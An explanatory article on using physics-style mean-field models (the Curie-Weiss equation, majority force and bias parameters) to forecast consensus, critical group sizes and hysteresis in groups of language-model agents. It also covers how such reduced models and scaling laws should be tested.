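# When Simple Physics-Style Models Can Forecast the Aggregate Behavior of AI Systems

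## What a reduced model is and how to test one

A reduced model describes a complicated system with a few variables and fitted parameters. Physicists rely on such models because their systems are too large to follow piece by piece. They can find the temperature at which a bar of iron stops being a magnet without tracking its atoms, for example. AI researchers face a similar problem when they run groups of agents or train models that are too expensive to train twice. An agent here is a language model prompted to make decisions, often after seeing what other agents chose. The practical question is whether someone with a few measured numbers can forecast what a thousand agents will do, or how a training run ten times larger than the last one will turn out.

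The possible saving is enormous. A thousand agents who each answer yes or no have 2^1000 possible arrangements, a number with 302 digits. But if every agent interacts with every other in the same way, it makes no difference which agents said yes, only how many did, as Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Opinion dynamics*, explain in their review of the field. That leaves 1,001 possible counts. A single number, the collective opinion m, then describes the whole group:

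$$m = \frac{N_+ - N_-}{N}$$

Here N₊ agents choose one option, N₋ choose the other, and N is the total. The value runs from −1 to +1. An even split gives 0, and a split of 93 to 7 gives 0.86.

### The Ising and Curie-Weiss models

The Ising model, which comes from magnetism, is the standard model of many two-valued units. Each unit, or "spin", is either +1 or −1 and tends to match its neighbors, while heat flips units at random. *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (Castellano, Fortunato and Loreto, 2007) describes how the balance between these two effects depends on temperature. At low temperature, matching dominates and most spins have the same value. Above a critical temperature, random flips dominate and the two values balance overall, although small patches of neighbors still agree. The paper also describes the Ising model as a very simple model of opinion, in which each spin represents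 a person who tends to adopt the majority opinion among their contacts.

Keeping track of who neighbors whom makes the Ising model hard to solve. A mean-field model avoids the difficulty by letting each unit respond to the average of all the others, and the Curie-Weiss model is the mean-field version of the Ising model. Pierre Weiss proposed it in 1907 to explain measurements that Pierre Curie had made on iron, nickel and magnetite in 1895. *An equilibrium approach to modelling social interaction* (2009) describes its agreement with experiment as remarkable for so simple a model, but also notes that it gets some critical exponents wrong. (Critical exponents are the powers that describe how quantities grow or vanish near the critical temperature.)

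The weak point is the assumption that every unit acts on every other unit. Kochmański, Paszkiewicz and Wolski (2013), in *Curie-Weiss magnet*, call it "clearly unphysical", and Castellano and colleagues think it hardly realistic for human societies either. Language-model agents are an exception. In the experiments of De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, the assumption held because each agent's prompt listed all the other agents' current opinions before it chose.

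### The equation m = tanh(βm)

For a large group with no built-in preference, the Curie-Weiss model reduces to one equation. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) gives a short derivation of it from a rule for noisy choice.

Start with a unit that sees only the average m. Give the choice +1 a cost of −m and the choice −1 a cost of +m, so that siding with the majority is always the cheaper option. A unit without noise would take the cheaper option every time. A noisy unit takes it more often than not, and the usual rule in physics makes the probability of each choice proportional to e raised to the power −β times its cost:

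$$P(+1) = \frac{e^{\beta m}}{e^{\beta m} + e^{-\beta m}}$$

The number β is the majority force. At β = 0 the unit tosses a coin, and at very large β it follows even a slim majority almost without fail. The average value of its choice is P(+1) minus P(−1):

$$P(+1) - P(-1) = \frac{e^{\beta m} - e^{-\beta m}}{e^{\beta m} + e^{-\beta m}} = \tanh(\beta m)$$

The last step is just the definition of the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that stays between −1 and +1. In a very large population the luck of individual choices averages out, so the collective opinion in the next round equals tanh(βm). A collective opinion that stays put from one round to the next must therefore satisfy

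$$m = \tanh(\beta m)$$

Okawa's fuller version is m(t+1) = tanh[β(Jm + h)], where J is the coupling, the strength of one agent's influence on another, and h is a bias toward one option. Here β measures only how little noise there is. Without bias, β and J affect m only through their product, so someone who observes only m cannot tell weak noise from strong influence. A single fitted β can combine both effects.

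The equation can't be solved with ordinary algebra, but repeated substitution works. With β = 0.8 and a small starting lean of m = 0.1, the next values are 0.08, 0.06 and 0.05, and the lean shrinks toward zero. With β = 1.5, the same start gives 0.15, 0.22, 0.32 and 0.44, and the value climbs until it settles near 0.86.

| Majority force β | Stable collective opinion m | Split in a group of 100 |
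|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 50 to 50 |
| 1.05 | about ±0.37 | 69 to 31 |
| 1.5 | about ±0.86 | 93 to 7 |
| 2 | about ±0.96 | 98 to 2 |

The change comes at β = 1. To find the solutions, Kochmański and colleagues draw the line y = m and the curve y = tanh(βm) and look for where they cross. They always cross at m = 0, where the curve has slope β and the line has slope 1. If β is below 1, the curve starts out beneath the line for positive m and bends further away from it, so there is no other crossing. If β is above 1, the curve starts out above the line but can never exceed 1, so the two must cross again at some positive m and, by symmetry, at the matching negative m. In the group, a chance lean of one percent becomes a lean of about β percent in the next round. This lean shrinks when β is below 1 but grows when β is above 1, so the even split no longer lasts, even though it is still a solution.

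This is a phase transition, a sharp change in a large system's collective state as one parameter passes a critical value. Here m grows steeply but continuously from zero, unlike in boiling, another phase transition, where the water's volume jumps. Just above the critical value, m is roughly the square root of 3(β − 1), so a majority force only five percent over the threshold produces a split of 69 to 31.

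The equation has two limitations. It has a positive and a negative solution of equal size, so it predicts how large the majority will be but not which option the majority will favor. It also assumes an infinite population. Okawa notes that debates among language models typically involve three to ten agents, and in groups that small the sharp change becomes gradual (a finite-size effect).

### Universality

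An equation for iron can apply to other systems because different systems can share the same large-scale behavior, which physicists call universality. *Idealizations and analogies* (2021) gives the classic example of certain alloys, fluids near their critical point and magnets with one preferred axis. These have almost nothing in common as materials, yet near their transitions their properties follow power laws with the same exponents.

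In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013) examined which details of an Ising model still matter at large scales. Their model had 13 parameters, most of them couplings between nearby spins, on a 64-by-64 grid at its critical point. They calculated how much a small change in each combination of parameters would alter what an observer sees. As the observer saw fewer and more widely spaced spins, two combinations, the distance from the critical temperature and the strength of an outside magnetic field, kept nearly all their influence. The influence of the rest shrank at every step. Those two correspond to the majority force β and the bias h of a group of agents. An observer who sees only the large scale can ignore the other combinations but can hardly recover them. Machta and colleagues add that the simplest Ising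 model describes even a real magnet poorly at the level of single spins.

A group of language models may not belong to the same family as a magnet, and the record in the social sciences is a reason for caution. Castellano and colleagues complained in 2007 that physicists had justified many social models by "vague plausibility arguments", with little quantitative testing. Agents are easier to test than people because researchers can restart a group of agents from the same conditions, which they can't do with a human society. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) ran 9,600 groups of agents, with four separate runs of every set-up.

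### Five tests

A reduced model of an AI system can face five questions:

1. Does the formula fit the data?
2. Does it predict held-out conditions, meaning data that played no part in the fitting?
3. Does it beat a baseline, a simple rule such as "nothing changes"?
4. Does the fitted number stay constant when conditions change?
5. Does the model predict the quantity people care about?

Published work often relies on the first test, which is the easiest to pass. The psychologists Roberts and Pashler, in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, argue that a close fit is weak evidence by itself, because a reader also needs to know how firmly the data rule out other results and what the theory could not have fitted. This is true even when a model has few parameters. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, built a smooth formula with a single parameter that can match any dataset, and used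 it to reproduce 95 daily values of the S&P 500 stock index. The parameter has about 230 decimal digits, which encode those values. The formula passes the first test but fails the second, because it yields random values from day 96 onward.

The curve behind m = tanh(βm) is far more rigid. It gives each option a probability of one half when the group splits evenly, it treats the two options alike, and it never falls as m rises; β changes only its steepness. Data can therefore contradict it, so a good fit is some evidence for the model. When De Marzo and colleagues fitted the curve to ten language models, it fit nine well and failed for OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo, which went against small majorities.

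A reduced model's match to the data does not prove that its mechanism is the real one. *Simulating is not always understanding* (2026), which is about models in biology, makes the general point that models with different mechanisms may match the same data equally well. In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), language-model agents came to agree much as the spins in a magnet do, but separate estimates of bias and coupling showed that they agreed mostly because they shared a preference. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, the bias was about 2.8 at the lowest temperature and the coupling about 0.35. Cutting the links between such agents should therefore change little, although the agreement alone would suggest the opposite.

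Held-out tests are stricter, and the results are mixed. Much of the evidence comes from scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's loss (how badly it predicts; lower is better) or performance to its size, data or computing power. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) found that the parameters with the best fit do not generally extrapolate best. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports that a formula fitted to small models of particle-physics data predicted the loss of five later models to within one percent, at up to 113 times the computing power of any run in the fit. In *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024), by contrast, the forecasts for two training methods went wrong at about 10 and 30 times the fitted range. The fitted curves put the crossing point between the methods at more than ten times the correct amount of computing power,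 so anyone who relied on them would have picked the worse method over most of that gap. No fixed multiple seems to be safe. The strictness of a test also depends on what the researcher holds out, since new questions put to the same kind of group make a milder test than a new kind of network.

Baselines show whether a model predicts better than a trivial rule. Agents rarely change their minds from one round to the next, so a rule that copies each agent's last opinion will be right most of the time. El and colleagues therefore scored the agents who switched and the agents who stayed separately, and averaged the two scores. On that scale, the copying rule gets exactly 50 percent for one-round predictions, since it is right about everyone who stays and wrong about everyone who switches. They also used a second baseline that keeps each agent's own leanings but removes all influence from others.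 It matters more for claims about collective behavior, because if a model can't beat it, the model's accuracy is no evidence that the agents affect each other.

The fourth test is whether β, measured once for a language model, can be used in other settings, as a metal's melting point can. If it can't, the fitted value only summarizes past data. De Marzo and colleagues found that for most models β falls as the group grows, so a value measured with 50 agents cannot simply go into the equation for 1,000. The reduced model may still work if the change in β follows a rule, but including that rule adds another parameter. For training runs, *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends looking at the errors that remain after the fit, because a trend in them can reveal that the curve is changing before anyone commits a larger budget to it. Changes in the training data or the optimization method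 can also replace the curve with a different one.

Even a model that passes the first four tests may not predict what its user needs to know. El and colleagues sorted groups of agents by outcome, such as whether a group kept or reversed its first majority. Their fitted model reproduced the share of each outcome to within about 3 percentage points on average for mathematics questions and 5 for political statements. But it did not reliably predict the outcome for a given group, partly because repeated runs of the same group often ended differently. Such a forecast would be much more useful to a company that oversees thousands of groups than to someone making one decision about one group. Similarly, a developer who can forecast loss to within one percent still wants to know whether the finished model will be able to repair a program.

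We first consider groups of agents, because every choice is recorded and the equation above applies almost unchanged. We then turn to the tokens and neurons of a single model, which are far more numerous and for which it is less clear which average to track. Last, we consider training runs and the abilities they produce.

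## One parameter for following the majority

The simplest reduced model of a group of agents has a single fitted number, the majority force β. De Marzo and colleagues measured it for ten language models in a study first posted in 2024 and published in *Science Advances* in 2026. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, quotes De Marzo's claim that "a single measured number is enough to predict how a whole group" of agents will behave. The data support part of this claim. At a fixed group size, one number describes most of these models rather well, but later studies disagree about what happens to that number as the group grows.

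### The experiment

Each run began with the agents split evenly between two meaningless opinions, the letters k and z. At every step, the researchers' program picked one agent at random and gave it a list of all the other agents, under random names such as X7v, with the letter each supported. The prompt described these agents as friends and asked which opinion the agent wanted to support. It did not instruct the agent to agree with the others or offer a reward. The agent had no memory and could not see its own last choice. After N steps, each agent had chosen once on average, which counts as one unit of time.

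The letters had to be meaningless because models favor some words over others. When the opinions were "yes" and "no", the agents favored "yes" so strongly that the formula below didn't fit (the next section adds a term for such preferences). Models can slightly prefer one letter even when both are meaningless, so the researchers swapped the letters at random between steps to cancel this preference.

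The ten models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI; Claude 2.0, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic; and Llama 3 70B from Meta. All of them are old by now. For five of the ten, De Marzo and colleagues report 20 runs with groups of 50, checked after ten units of time. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity in every run. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did, and their final splits were more even than 75 to 25. Llama 3 70B did in some runs but not in others.

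To explain the difference, the researchers measured how often an agent chose the first opinion at each value of the collective opinion m, and fitted this curve:

$$P(m) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right]$$

It is the noisy-choice rule from the previous section, written differently. An agent that sees a 60–40 split (m = 0.2) sides with the majority with probability 0.60 if β = 1, 0.69 if β = 2 and 0.83 if β = 4. At the critical value, β = 1, an agent therefore behaves much like one that copies a random name on the list.

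The fitted curves differ in steepness from model to model. To check whether they differ in anything else, De Marzo and colleagues plotted each model's choices against βm instead of m, using the model's own β. If only the steepness varies, all the curves should fall onto a single curve. Nine of the ten did, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was again the exception. De Marzo later said that "every model we tested" obeys the same law, according to ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, but the preprint excludes GPT-3.5 Turbo.

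The collapse onto one curve is a good result, but it only tests fit, since each model has its own fitted β. A harder test is whether β, which describes single choices, can predict what a whole group does over time.

### From a majority to unanimity

Agents in this experiment choose one at a time, so m drifts toward tanh(βm) instead of jumping there each round. On average, m changes at the rate tanh(βm) − m. Near an even split, this rate is about (β − 1)m, so the critical value is still β = 1.

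A group with β above 1 keeps a majority but may never agree completely. With β = 2, the stable split is about 98% to 2%. A group of 50 then has about one dissenter at a time, so it is often unanimous by chance. A group of 1,000 has about 21, and if members act independently, the chance that none of them dissents at a given moment is below one in a billion.

De Marzo and colleagues derive a second threshold from this. When β is large, the stable majority is

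$$m^* \approx 1 - 2e^{-2\beta}$$

so the gap between it and unanimity is 2e^(−2β). Chance moves m up and down around m* by a typical amount

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}}\,e^{-\beta}$$

which shrinks as the group grows. If ordinary fluctuations are as large as the gap, the group soon stumbles into unanimity. If they are much smaller, it has to wait for an extremely rare one. Setting the two equal gives, approximately,

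$$\beta_t \approx \frac{1}{2}\log N$$

where log is the natural logarithm. For N = 50 the threshold is 3.91/2, or 1.96. For N = 1,000 it is 6.91/2, or 3.45. Solved exactly, the condition gives half the logarithm of 2N, which is about 0.35 higher, so these values mark the middle of a gradual change and not a sharp line. There is also a simpler way to arrive at the formula. The expected number of dissenters is N times e^(−2β), and this equals one exactly when β is half the logarithm of N.

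Together, the two thresholds divide groups into three regimes:

| Majority force β | What the group does | Time to reach unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Hovers around an even split | Grows exponentially with N |
| Between 1 and (log N)/2 | Keeps a majority, but also some dissenters | Grows exponentially with N |
| Above (log N)/2 | Soon becomes unanimous | Grows logarithmically with N |

The middle regime widens as groups grow. A β of 3 is more than enough for 50 agents but too small for 1,000. Even a model whose β never changed would therefore have a group size limit of about e^(2β) agents.

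The simulated groups behaved roughly as the theory predicts. For Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, the time to agree rose slowly with group size at first, then sharply near the size at which β became too small. GPT-4 Turbo's groups still agreed quickly at 1,000 agents, and their times grew about as slowly as those of a Curie-Weiss model with β = 3.75. These results are stronger evidence than the collapse because they connect single choices to group behavior. But the evidence is limited, since the preprint averages five runs for most group sizes and the GPT-4 Turbo result at 1,000 agents comes from a single run.

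### Critical group sizes

In this study, β falls as the group grows, while the β needed for unanimity rises. The two are equal at the critical group size N, where β(N) = (log N)/2. ScienceAlert reports that, in the published version, the critical size is about 30 for Llama 3 70B, about 80 for GPT-4o and about 1,000, possibly more, for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could still coordinate at 1,000, the largest size tested, so its critical size is unknown.

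De Marzo and colleagues connect these differences to capability. Across the ten models, β in groups of 50 has a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects, but only 0.49 with the amount of text a model can take in at once. They conclude that language understanding matters more than "memory size". Ten models are too few to show that, because with so few, a measured correlation of 0.76 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.94, and 0.49 is well within that range. De Marzo and colleagues also find that the critical group size grows exponentially with scores on six benchmarks, although GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are far above the MMLU trend.

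Independent work supports the link between capability and majority-following. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed large, medium and small models in a naming game, in which agents hear each other's made-up words and repeat one of them. Each model started with its own word. In all seven model families, the population most often settled on the most capable model's word. The researchers also estimated how strongly each model amplifies the majority in its own memory, a quantity conceptually similar to β. This estimate rose with model size in all three families where they measured it.

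*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) compared β itself within three model families. The larger model usually had the higher β, but the difference was pronounced only in the Qwen 2.5 family. The direction of the link therefore seems right, but the exponential growth depends on a few old models.

The comparison with people is weaker. Dunbar's number, usually put at 150 to 200, is an estimate of how many stable social relationships a person can maintain, based on research on brain structure and group size in primates. De Marzo and colleagues treat it as the human counterpart of the critical group size. Their university's press release on AlphaGalileo, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, goes further, saying that AI has a Dunbar number too. But the researchers did not give people the same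 task, so the two figures measure different things. ScienceAlert adds that Dunbar's number is itself debated, and that people coordinate through relationships, institutions and shared goals, none of which the agents had.

### Whether β is a constant

In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) repeated the measurement with the same prompt on six models to find out why β falls as groups grow.

The effect of group size on β varied widely by model. For GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B, β fell as the list of agents grew. For DeepSeek-chat, it stayed near 1.9 at every size. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, the newest of the six, followed even slim majorities so reliably that β stayed at the top of the measurable range. Ranking the models by β in a small group can also give the wrong order for larger groups. GPT-4o's β was about 7 in a small group, far above DeepSeek-chat's 1.9, but eventually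 dropped to 1 as the group grew.

| Model | De Marzo and colleagues, first preprint (β = 1) | De Marzo and colleagues, published (β = (log N)/2) | Itkin (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | about 50 (Llama 3) | about 30 (Llama 3) | about 1,600 (Llama 3.3) |
| GPT-4o | about 150 | about 80 | about 900 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | above 1,000 | about 1,000 or more | about 1,600 |
| DeepSeek-chat | not tested | not tested | no limit |
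| Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 | not tested | not tested | no limit |

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Itkin considers a group too large when β falls to 1, the point at which it can no longer hold any majority. In the published study, a group is too large when it can no longer become unanimous, which happens at a much smaller size. The first preprint also used β = 1, and the figures for Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o fell by 40 to 50 percent when the threshold later changed to (log N)/2. Itkin's 900 for GPT-4o should therefore be compared with the preprint's 150, not the published 80.

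That still leaves a sixfold gap. The gap for Llama is more than thirtyfold, but the two studies used different versions of the model. Itkin warns that his method overestimates β in small groups, and he does not claim that his estimates match the earlier values.

Whether a limit exists can depend on the definition. With β fixed at 1.9, DeepSeek agents can hold a majority at any group size, so Itkin gives them no limit. By the published criterion, their limit would be e^3.8, or about 45 agents, because the equation predicts that a group of 1,000 would settle into a split of roughly 973 to 27. Whether 27 dissenters count as a failure depends on the purpose. They would hardly matter in a vote, but they could do real damage if every agent had to save its work in the same file format.

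Itkin then gave GPT-4o the vote count along with the list. The model's β stopped falling, and the critical size disappeared. He concludes that the limit lies in turning a list of hundreds of entries into a count, not in how the agents respond to a majority once they know it.

De Marzo and colleagues had drawn the opposite conclusion from a control of their own. They attributed the effect to the social nature of the prompt, because the models could count far better than they followed the majority. The control asked the same ten models to name the more frequent letter in a sequence. On a hard version, where the true share of one letter lay between 40 and 60 percent, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80 percent of the time with 501 letters. It did better than GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, although it had shown no majority force. GPT-4o was right 76 percent of the time. An agent would need a β of about 6.5 to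 side with the majority that often on the same splits, but GPT-4o's β for opinions had fallen to about 1 in groups of only 150.

Another of Itkin's controls seems to fit their explanation better than his own. When he asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, β stayed flat as the list grew. He takes this as support for a reading limit, but a model that can pick out the majority in a long list when asked can evidently read the list. Perhaps GPT-4o counts less reliably when asked for its own opinion, and a printed total makes the count hard to miss. Nobody has tested this directly. The total also made the prompt a sentence longer, and Itkin notes that he did not control separately for the extra length or emphasis.

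In some newer models, β stays stable or rises slightly as the group grows. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues measured it at five group sizes from 20 to 500 for Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini. They suggest that a longer list may make the pressure to conform more prominent. In the earlier study, three of these researchers used a very similar prompt and found that β fell as the group grew.

The age of the models is one possible explanation, and it is consistent with Itkin's flat results for Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2. But the newer study also replaced the letters with real controversies, such as renewable energy versus fossil fuels, and described the others as AI agents instead of friends. Any of these changes could have caused the difference.

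### What survives

The tanh shape of the curve has been more consistent than the fitted value of β. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues found the shape at all five group sizes and, for each of the three models, with five different wordings of the prompt. The fitted β varied with the wording, in some cases perhaps by enough to change the predicted outcome for the group.

Older models were less consistent. In the earlier study, tanh described Llama 3 70B's curve poorly for two of five wordings, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's curve showed a milder mismatch for one. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, made no substantial difference in either study.

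Similar curves appear in other tasks. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured how an agent's probability of adopting a claim varies with the number of peers who endorse it. They found an S-shaped curve whose threshold depends on the claim's plausibility, its source's reliability and the agent's disposition.

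Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, asked agents whether to share a social media post after a certain number of the accounts they followed had shared it. The probability of sharing again rose from near zero to near one as more of those accounts shared the post, apart from small dips for agents with many contacts. But the curve depended on how many contacts an agent had. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once about 30 percent of them had done so, while for an agent with 152 contacts about 10 percent was enough. Unlike k and z, sharing and not sharing are not interchangeable, so the midpoint of the curve can move away from an even split, and no value of β can reproduce that shift.

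Even for arbitrary letters, tanh may be the wrong S-shape in large groups. Itkin reports that agents shown a 75–25 split always sided with the majority, whatever the group size, and that only slim majorities became harder to follow as the list grew. At β = 1, the formula predicts that agents would side with the majority in such a split only 73 percent of the time. If a model's response to slim majorities has weakened to the level of β = 1 but it still follows every large majority, its curve is shallow in the middle and steep further out, and no single β describes both parts.

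If agents respond to slim majorities more weakly than they would at β = 1, a group that starts evenly split tends to stay split, but the same agents go on to agree if they start at 75 to 25. With one β and no built-in preference, the equation can produce only one of these outcomes for a given group.

Someone who wants to forecast a group should therefore measure β with the prompt and group size the agents will face, and test both slim and large majorities. This takes little compute even for a group of 1,000, because it requires only one agent and an invented list of 999 others.

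## Adding a built-in preference

An equation with only β in it treats the two options alike. That is reasonable for the letters k and z, but not for "yes" and "no" or for two sides of a political question, where language models have preferences of their own. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues therefore add a second fitted number, the bias h:

$$P(m) = \frac{1}{2}\left\{\tanh[\beta(m + h)] + 1\right\}$$

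P(m) is the probability that an agent chooses the first option, and a positive h means the agent prefers that option. Since h is added to m, the two have the same units. An agent with h = 0.1 responds to an even split as an unbiased agent would respond to a 55–45 majority for the first option. It is undecided only when m = −h, which here is a 55–45 majority against the first option. Changing h shifts the graph of P(m) sideways.

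Fitting the sharing experiment of Baumann and Starnini requires this sideways shift, which no value of β can produce. The midpoints of their curves, at about 30 percent of an agent's contacts in one case and 10 percent in the other, correspond to biases of 0.4 and 0.8 toward sharing. So h can account for the shift, but it needs refitting when the number of contacts changes.

One number can also represent several kinds of preference. Banerjee and Moghaddas told agents that some of their ten peers had accepted a forecast of tomorrow's temperature in Boston. They plotted the chance of acceptance against the number of accepting peers, and the midpoint of each curve is the number that gave even odds. For Mistral 7B, a small open model, the midpoint was 2.1 peers for a plausible temperature, 5.2 for a borderline one and 9.9 for an implausible one. The researchers also varied the reliability of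 the source and the personality in the agent's prompt. When they shifted the curves to line up their midpoints, the curves fell close to a common shape. Adding the separate effects of plausibility, source reliability and personality explained 80 percent of the variation in the midpoints for Mistral and 92 percent for the even smaller Qwen2.5 3B.

### When a group can get stuck

With a bias, the collective opinion of a large group settles where

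$$m = \tanh[\beta(m + h)]$$

Suppose that h is positive, so the agents prefer the first option. Could most of them still support the second one for a long time? To find out, solve the equation for h:

$$h = \frac{\operatorname{atanh}(m)}{\beta} - m$$

The function atanh is the inverse of tanh. For any collective opinion m, the formula gives the bias at which m would stay constant. If β is below 1, the right-hand side rises steadily as m goes from −1 to +1, so each bias has a single matching m and the starting point doesn't affect the final opinion. If β is above 1, the right-hand side rises, falls and rises again, so a small bias matches three values of m. The outer two are stable, one positive and one negative, and the middle one is the tipping point between them.

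As the bias grows, the stable value on the disfavored side and the tipping point move toward each other. They merge where the curve turns, which is where its slope is zero:

$$\frac{1}{\beta(1 - m^2)} - 1 = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m_s = \sqrt{1 - \frac{1}{\beta}}$$

The turning point on the disfavored side is at m = −m_s. Putting that value into the formula for h gives the largest bias at which a group can remain there:

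$$h_c = m_s - \frac{\operatorname{atanh}(m_s)}{\beta}$$

Physicists call this boundary the spinodal line. Below it, a group on the disfavored side is in a metastable state, which lasts a long time even though another state is favored. *Glauber dynamics on the Erdős-Rényi random graph* (den Hollander and Jovanovski, 2019) gives the same boundary for magnets, written with a logarithm, so the formula is not specific to language models.

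For β = 2, m_s is 0.71 and h_c is about 0.27. A bias of 0.1 is below h_c, so the group has two stable states, with roughly 99 percent of agents choosing the preferred option in one and 3 percent in the other. The tipping point is at about 40 percent. A group that starts with only 30 percent choosing the preferred option will therefore move further away from it, even though every member prefers it. With a bias of 0.4, which is above h_c, the group ends up almost unanimous for the preferred option even if all the agents start on the other side. If they choose in simultaneous rounds, m goes from −1 to −0.83, −0.70, −0.54, −0.27 and +0.26, and then continues to rise.

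| Majority force β | Boundary h_c | Chance that an agent with h = h_c picks its preferred option at an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |
| 4 | 0.54 | 99% |

The last row is surprising because agents with β = 4 may pick their preferred option almost every time in an evenly divided group, yet still keep each other choosing the other option once most of them have chosen it. Only a bias of 1 or more rules this out at every β, because m cannot go below −1, so even a unanimous group can't outweigh the preference.

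A finite group will eventually leave a state inside the boundary, although De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues write that such states can last "indefinitely". Ma, Sudakow and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of feedback Ising model*, explain that a finite Curie-Weiss system occasionally jumps from one stable state to the other, after a wait that grows exponentially with its size. Den Hollander and Jovanovski quote a formula for the average wait under a slightly different flipping rule. For 50 agents with β = 2 and h = 0.1, it gives a wait on the order of 10,000 units of time, where each agent chooses about once per unit. That is long enough for most purposes. But at h = 0.25, still inside the boundary, the same group would probably escape within some tens of units. The boundary is exact only for an infinite group, so a pair of opinions just inside it may not trap a real group.

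### Nine models and 100 pairs of opinions

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues measured β and h for nine language models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. Most pairs came from politics and public policy, such as globalism and nationalism or mandatory and voluntary voting, and six were matters of taste, such as coffee and tea. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini. As in the earlier experiment with letters, the agents had no memory and chose one at a time after seeing a list of the others' opinions. Each group had 50 agents.

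Each pair of opinions gives one point on a chart of β against the size of h, where the boundary separates the metastable region from the rest. More than 60 percent of the pairs fell in the metastable region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 percent for Gemini and about 30 percent for GPT-5 mini. The smaller models, with their lower β, mostly had fewer such pairs. The models' biases were mostly positively correlated across topics, so mixing models from several companies will not necessarily cancel them out.

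These shares come from fitted curves, so on their own they only indicate where a group could get stuck. To test this, the researchers took 20 pairs per model and started 10 runs of each from the disfavored side. According to the paper, the theory predicts when groups get stuck, which is stronger evidence than the fit.

The exact percentages are less certain, because β and h vary with prompt wording and group size. The count also includes pairs so close to the boundary that they would hold 50 agents only briefly.

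### Hysteresis

In the metastable region, what a group will do depends on its past as well as on the parameters. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis, and magnets show it too. The lecture notes *Statistical Physics* (2013) describe how, below the critical temperature, a magnet stays magnetized in the direction of an outside field after the field is gone.

For groups of agents, the researchers used agents with fixed opinions in place of the field. Suppose there are z fixed agents for every ordinary one, all supporting the same side s, which is +1 or −1. An ordinary agent then sees an average opinion of (m + zs)/(1 + z), so the ordinary agents settle where

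$$m = \tanh\left[\beta\left(\frac{m + zs}{1 + z} + h\right)\right]$$

The fixed agents pull the average toward their side and dilute the influence of the other agents. At a critical z, the state that opposes them disappears, as it does when the bias crosses h_c. β and h are already known, so this requires no new fitting.

With β = 2, h = 0.1 and 50 ordinary agents on the preferred side, the equation gives a critical number of about 14 fixed agents. If they then leave, the group stays where they moved it. Bringing it back takes about 5 fixed agents on the preferred side, fewer because the bias now helps. Between these two thresholds, the same mixture of agents can be in either state, depending on where it started.

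To measure the thresholds, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues changed the number of fixed agents in steps, from 30 on one side to 30 on the other and back, and recorded where the majority among the ordinary agents changed sides. Across all nine models, the measured thresholds correlated strongly with the predicted ones in both directions.

A gap between the two sweeps could also appear if the group were slow to settle, since each step lasted only 50 updates before measurement began. A separate experiment is more convincing. For the pair "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", the researchers added 35 fixed agents and then removed them, and the group kept its new majority. For renewable and non-renewable energy, where the theory allows only one stable state, even 225 fixed agents had no lasting effect.

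The paper reports that for some pairs the critical number was below 10 percent of the group, and places these pairs "deep" in the metastable region. But the equation implies that they are near the region's edge, because without bias a critical number below 10 percent requires a β of less than about 1.5, and a bias raises the number needed to move a group away from its preference.

Banerjee and Moghaddas independently found hysteresis in groups of 30 agents built from Qwen2.5 3B and Mistral 7B. When they raised the share of permanent believers and then lowered it to zero, groups that had come to accept a forecast went on accepting it. The gap between the rising and falling paths was widest for implausible forecasts. Their setup differed in that agents who already accepted the claim got a different prompt, which asked whether to maintain or abandon it. Banerjee and Moghaddas therefore had to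 measure a second curve for these agents, and they attribute the lock-in to it. A single curve with β and h leaves out this individual persistence, so it may underestimate how firmly agents with a memory hold on to a shared belief.

### Whether these groups are misaligned

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues call the trapped groups "misaligned" and conclude that testing models one at a time cannot guarantee that a population of them will be safe. ScienceAlert repeats the conclusion for a general audience. In these experiments, "aligned" only means being on the side that a group of the same agents would normally reach from an even start. A group that prefers tea and gets stuck on coffee counts as misaligned, and so can a group stuck on either side of a political dispute on which reasonable people disagree. None of the agents carried out a harmful request. The experiments show that a group can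 settle against its members' preferences, which is necessary for the safety argument but not sufficient.

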